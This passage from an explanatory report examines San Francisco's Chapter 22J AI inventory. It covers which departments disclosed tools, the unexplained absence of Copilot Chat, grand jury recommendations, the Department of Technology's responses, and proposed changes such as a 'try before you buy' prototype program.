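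Some of the promises to the grand jury have slipped. In August 2025 DT marked as "implemented" a recommendation to create a program for AI champions, employees who would help colleagues use the technology. In April 2026 Makstman told COIT that DT was establishing an AI Champions Program, and members asked him whom they should nominate. That month COIT promised the AI strategy "before the end of 2026", up to six months after the date Lurie had accepted. There was no sign of a published strategy by early December. COIT expects to pair the strategy with an AI policy containing "clear requirements for departments", which would go further than guidelines. In 2027 it plans to issue guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision.

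The city's Microsoft contract was due to expire in September 2026. When Makstman mentioned this to COIT in April, members asked whether the contract's terms would keep city data secure from AI. DT replied that existing contracts already had data protection language and that it had consulted the City Attorney's Office about AI. By early December there was no public information about a renewal, a new price or a replacement, so it is unclear whether Copilot Chat still comes at no added cost.

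## What has the inventory shown, and what has it left out?

The city probably posted a partial inventory in July 2025 and replaced it in January 2026. A federal data catalogue, which copies records from DataSF, created its entry for the inventory on July 19, 2025, about when the CIO had to begin publishing. But the City and County of San Francisco gives January 15, 2026 as the date of first publication, four days before the list had to be complete.

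The dataset last changed on August 6, 2026, though the change could have been anything from new entries to a minor correction. The City and County of San Francisco still calls the dataset "preliminary" and promises a comprehensive version "by January 2026", so it seems not to have rewritten the description since 2025. In the same description, the city promises updates every two years, although departments must report changes to their entries. The city may have confused the inventory with the CIO's AI Technology Report, which does follow a two-year cycle.

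The description doesn't include totals. Shum Preston, a former communications director at the California Department of Justice, published some counts in an opinion piece for The Voice of San Francisco soon after the January release. He found entries from eight of more than 50 departments. Public Health had 18 tools, Public Utilities 12 and the police six, for a total of 36. Preston did not name the other five departments or say how many tools they listed, and his figures predate the August change.

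The inventory is incomplete, but it is an improvement on 2024, when the Department of Technology did not know what AI other departments used. Residents can now learn that the city's public hospital has AI that screens for concealed weapons, drafts discharge summaries and predicts whether patients will pay. The police listed software that listens for gunshots and manages evidence, and Public Utilities listed drones that monitor streets.

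### What a good entry would tell a reader

The hospital's stroke detector is the easiest tool to compare with other records, because the San Francisco Board of Supervisors used one as an example in the ordinance. The software reviews CT scans and gives supporting information to physicians, who make the diagnosis. It is probably iSchemaView's RapidAI. In November 2023 the San Francisco Department of Public Health (2023) sought approval for a RapidAI contract worth up to $390,992 and running through October 2028.

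These documents cover the tool's purpose and roughly who is in charge, but a patient would also want to know how often it misses a stroke. The ordinance states a preference for numerical measures of accuracy but does not specify which. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scanned patients are having a stroke. A program that never flagged anyone would be right 95% of the time but miss all 50. An informative entry would give the share of strokes the software catches and the share of other patients it flags by mistake. It would also explain whether doctors read every scan promptly or start with the flagged ones, because if they start with the flagged ones, a patient whose stroke the software missed may have to wait.

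For gunshot detection, the police department's answers about which communities the tool affects and what it does to their rights matter more than the vendor's answer about bias. A vendor could truthfully reply that microphones do not record anyone's race, which would tell the reader nothing about bias in how the tool is used. The city chooses which streets get sensors, and a false alarm sends officers to one of them expecting a gunman.

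For the payment model, the important questions are what it optimizes for and how staff use its predictions. A hospital could respond to a low score by offering financial help or by demanding money sooner. Preston worried that such a tool "could unfairly flag low-income patients". A test for racial or gender bias would not fully address that concern, because a model can score men and women alike and still unfairly flag poor patients.

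Preston called the published data "bare-bones" but quoted no individual answers. So his readers can't tell whether a department left the bias question blank or answered, as the ordinance allows, that nobody had run a test.

### Errors, costs and bias

Much of the information Preston wanted is information that departments never had to give.

| What Preston found missing | What departments must disclose |
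|---|---|
| AI errors, privacy breaches and training problems | How they monitor and communicate adverse incidents, but not which incidents occurred |
| Biased outcomes | Whether anyone has tested for bias, and the results |
| Costs and long-term contracts | Nothing |
| How the city stores new data and which other governments can see it | What data the tool generates, and whether vendors or third parties can train on it |

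His complaint about bias is therefore about the departments' answers, while the complaints about errors and money are about the ordinance itself. A department could answer all 22 questions without mentioning a recent software failure. COIT could fix this by changing the questions, without new legislation.

Preston proposed going much further, with live dashboards of which departments use which tools, monthly reports on decisions that AI influenced, and a requirement to switch off any tool that does not meet the standard. The dashboards would modestly extend the inventory. The monthly reports would be hard to produce now that nearly 30,000 people have Copilot Chat, unless the city limited them to decisions about individual residents. Switching off a stroke detector because of late paperwork could hurt the patients whom the disclosure rules should protect.

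The San Francisco Police Department publishes a list of its surveillance technologies, separate from the AI inventory, that includes license plate readers and an automatic biometric identification system. Each technology on the list needs an approved policy under Chapter 19B. Both of these tools could meet the inventory ordinance's broad definition of AI, so it is worth checking whether they appear among the department's six inventory entries.

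The Public Utilities drones may also come under Chapter 19B. *Committee on Information Technology Monthly Meeting* (San Francisco Committee on Information Technology, 2026) describes a new drone policy that DT asked COIT to approve in June 2026. The policy requires departments to screen new uses under the surveillance law or consult COIT, and it calls for closer scrutiny of flights near places where people go to school, receive health care, worship or protest.

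### The departments with no entries

Preston found nothing in the inventory from Public Works, Planning, Building Inspection or the Department of Technology itself. He wrote that reporting was "voluntary, at least for now" and cited the CIO's remark that there is "no gavel to bang on the table".

Makstman made that remark in 2024, in the Chronicle story that Government Technology reprinted, before Ronen had introduced the bill. Under the law that followed, department heads "shall disclose and submit" their tools. The *SF AI Playbook*, the city's guide for departments planning AI projects, also says the law "requires" disclosure, and Preston called it "mandatory" earlier in his column. Preston's later claim was wrong about the law but nearly right in practice, because a department that doesn't disclose its tools risks little more than an awkward hearing.

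A department missing from the inventory has not necessarily violated the ordinance, either. Each row of the dataset describes one tool, so a department that correctly reported having no covered tools would not appear. DT may have a good reason to be absent, since the ordinance exempts the network-security AI it was using in 2024. Building Inspection would be missing whether it had no AI, only exempt AI, or a scoring model it never disclosed.

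Departments had some warning. According to the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology (COIT), DT staff explained Chapter 22J to the committee in April 2025 and promised to contact departments by email and phone. Members asked for more guidance and wanted the messages to go to departments' own IT chiefs too. Public Works, Planning and Building Inspection have no seats on COIT, so they depended more on that outreach than Public Health and Public Utilities, which had representatives at the meeting.

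The Department of Technology could explain the gaps most quickly by publishing a list of the departments that returned a form, including those that reported no tools. Departments seem to have filed more than the public can see. On January 15, 2026, the official publication date, members of the Committee on Information Technology (COIT) asked whether they would get feedback on their Chapter 22J forms. COIT recorded no answer.

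Another way to check the inventory would be to compare it with purchasing records and with tools the city has described elsewhere, such as the 311 photo classifier and the assessor-recorder's property-price model. A newer example is a predictive model for a "Shared Priority List", which DataSF told COIT in June 2026 was already in use with Public Health. If DataSF built that model in-house, looking for it in the inventory would also test whether departments understand that the inventory covers software they did not buy.

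### Is Copilot Chat exempt?

Copilot Chat was also missing from the inventory. Preston thought the reason was "probably" the exception for internal administration, which he called a convenient loophole. The city does not seem to have publicly explained the omission.

The exception covers only tools used "solely" for internal work. Using Copilot Chat to shorten a memo fits it, but staff may also use Copilot Chat to help decide who qualifies for a service under the 2025 guidelines. For public-facing or sensitive work, the City and County of San Francisco (2025) tells staff to make sure the tool is "properly recorded in the City's 22J inventory". The City of San Francisco repeats the instruction on the web page that lists Copilot Chat as approved for everyone.

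A blanket exemption for Copilot Chat is difficult to defend. The city's best counterargument is that the ordinance exempts "uses", so ordinary clerical use of a chatbot could stay off the list even if the same chatbot has other uses, but the city would still have to report those other uses. Nearly 30,000 people are free to use Copilot Chat for public-facing work, and it is hard to believe that none of them has.

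A more ordinary explanation is that no department thought it was responsible for writing the entry. The ordinance requires department heads to disclose what their own department has acquired. DT obtained Copilot Chat, but other departments use it with patients and benefit applicants. DT may see it as an office tool, while Public Health may see it as DT's product. The 2025 guidelines assign the task to the department that uses the tool, which makes more sense because DT cannot know what a hospital pharmacist does with a chatbot. If DT wrote one citywide entry and each department added its public-facing uses, that would solve the problem.

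### What the oversight has produced

The ordinance has two checks that do not depend on a complaint: the CIO's AI Technology Report, due by January 2026, and the Controller's annual letter on compliance. The letter would settle most of the argument over the departments missing from the inventory.

By early December 2026, general web searches had turned up neither the report nor the letter, no quarterly notice of violations, and no hearing on a department's failure to report. This is weak evidence, because the Board's files might hold records of all of these. The absence of notices and hearings could also have an innocent explanation, since both require a complaint first. The absence of the report and letter is harder to excuse if they do not exist. The CIO also has to publish the report on DataSF, where residents should not need to search for it.

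The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology (COIT) recorded no discussion of Chapter 22J in February 2026, and its April and May minutes do not mention it. In its April technology plan, COIT credited the Department of Technology's emerging technologies team with "implementing" the ordinance, but gave no count of tools or of departments that had complied.

### Proposals to change the inventory

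The civil grand jury wanted the inventory to help the city decide what to keep. It made three requests in June 2025, and the San Francisco Mayor's Office published DT's replies that August.

The jury first asked for public performance measures for the AI pilots in the inventory and a way to compare their costs and benefits. The measures would cover productivity for software pilots and results compared with the existing method for hardware pilots. DT agreed to develop a framework for judging whether a tool was worth its cost, but it would not commit to the kind of measures the jury wanted and gave no date. It left departments to decide whether their own tools worked. That is reasonable for a stroke detector, which doctors can judge better than DT, but it also means that departments evaluate products they chose themselves.

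DT rejected the jury's second request, for advice on whether to keep buying each listed tool or change vendors, and pointed to the existing purchasing review. But that review takes place before a purchase, and the jury was asking what the city had learned afterwards.

DT accepted the third, a report to COIT on simplifying the 22 questions, and aimed to deliver it by June 30, 2026. The agenda for COIT's June 18 meeting did not list the report, and there was no public sign of a revised questionnaire by early December. The city could ask fewer questions without disclosing less if it merged the overlapping ones about a tool's purpose, function and intended use, and used the space to ask about cost and actual failures.

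DT and the City Administrator's Office presented another change to COIT at the same meeting. Under a "try before you buy" program, a department can pay a vendor up to $230,000 to build a prototype over a period of up to a year, using only public or synthetic data. The presentation lists Chapter 22J as "not applicable" during the experiment, but the ordinance contains no exception for prototypes, though one that runs on synthetic data is unlikely to harm anyone. COIT heard the plan as a discussion item and did not vote on it.

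The order of the later steps is a bigger problem. If the experiment succeeds, the department signs a long-term contract, then completes the Chapter 22J process, then puts the product into use. The Board wanted planned tools in the inventory while the city was still acquiring them. Under the new program, residents might first hear of a tool after the city has committed to paying for it.

DataSF made a more promising proposal that day, suggesting that city policy include a test AI tools must pass before launch. It told COIT that "nothing defines what a department must demonstrate before an AI tool goes live". Depending on what the test required, it could restore some of what Ronen gave up when she dropped impact assessments from her bill.

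The Board's code-streamlining ordinance of July 2026 does not appear to have changed the inventory. The ordinance was prepared with the help of AI. According to *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), from the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, a Stanford University tool found 528 reporting requirements in city law, and lawyers and departments then chose which to cut. The bill's June 2026 title on SF Quorum includes the Open Data Policy and the Office of Emerging Technology, but the City and County of San Francisco keeps these in Chapters 22D and 22G, separate from the AI inventory in Chapter 22J. The late amendments that Mission Local described restored reporting duties. Only the final text could rule out a small conforming change to Chapter 22J.

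The ordinance still affects some tools in the inventory. It made surveillance audits less frequent, so for any police or drone system that both laws cover, the Controller's annual review under Chapter 22J may now happen more often than the audits.
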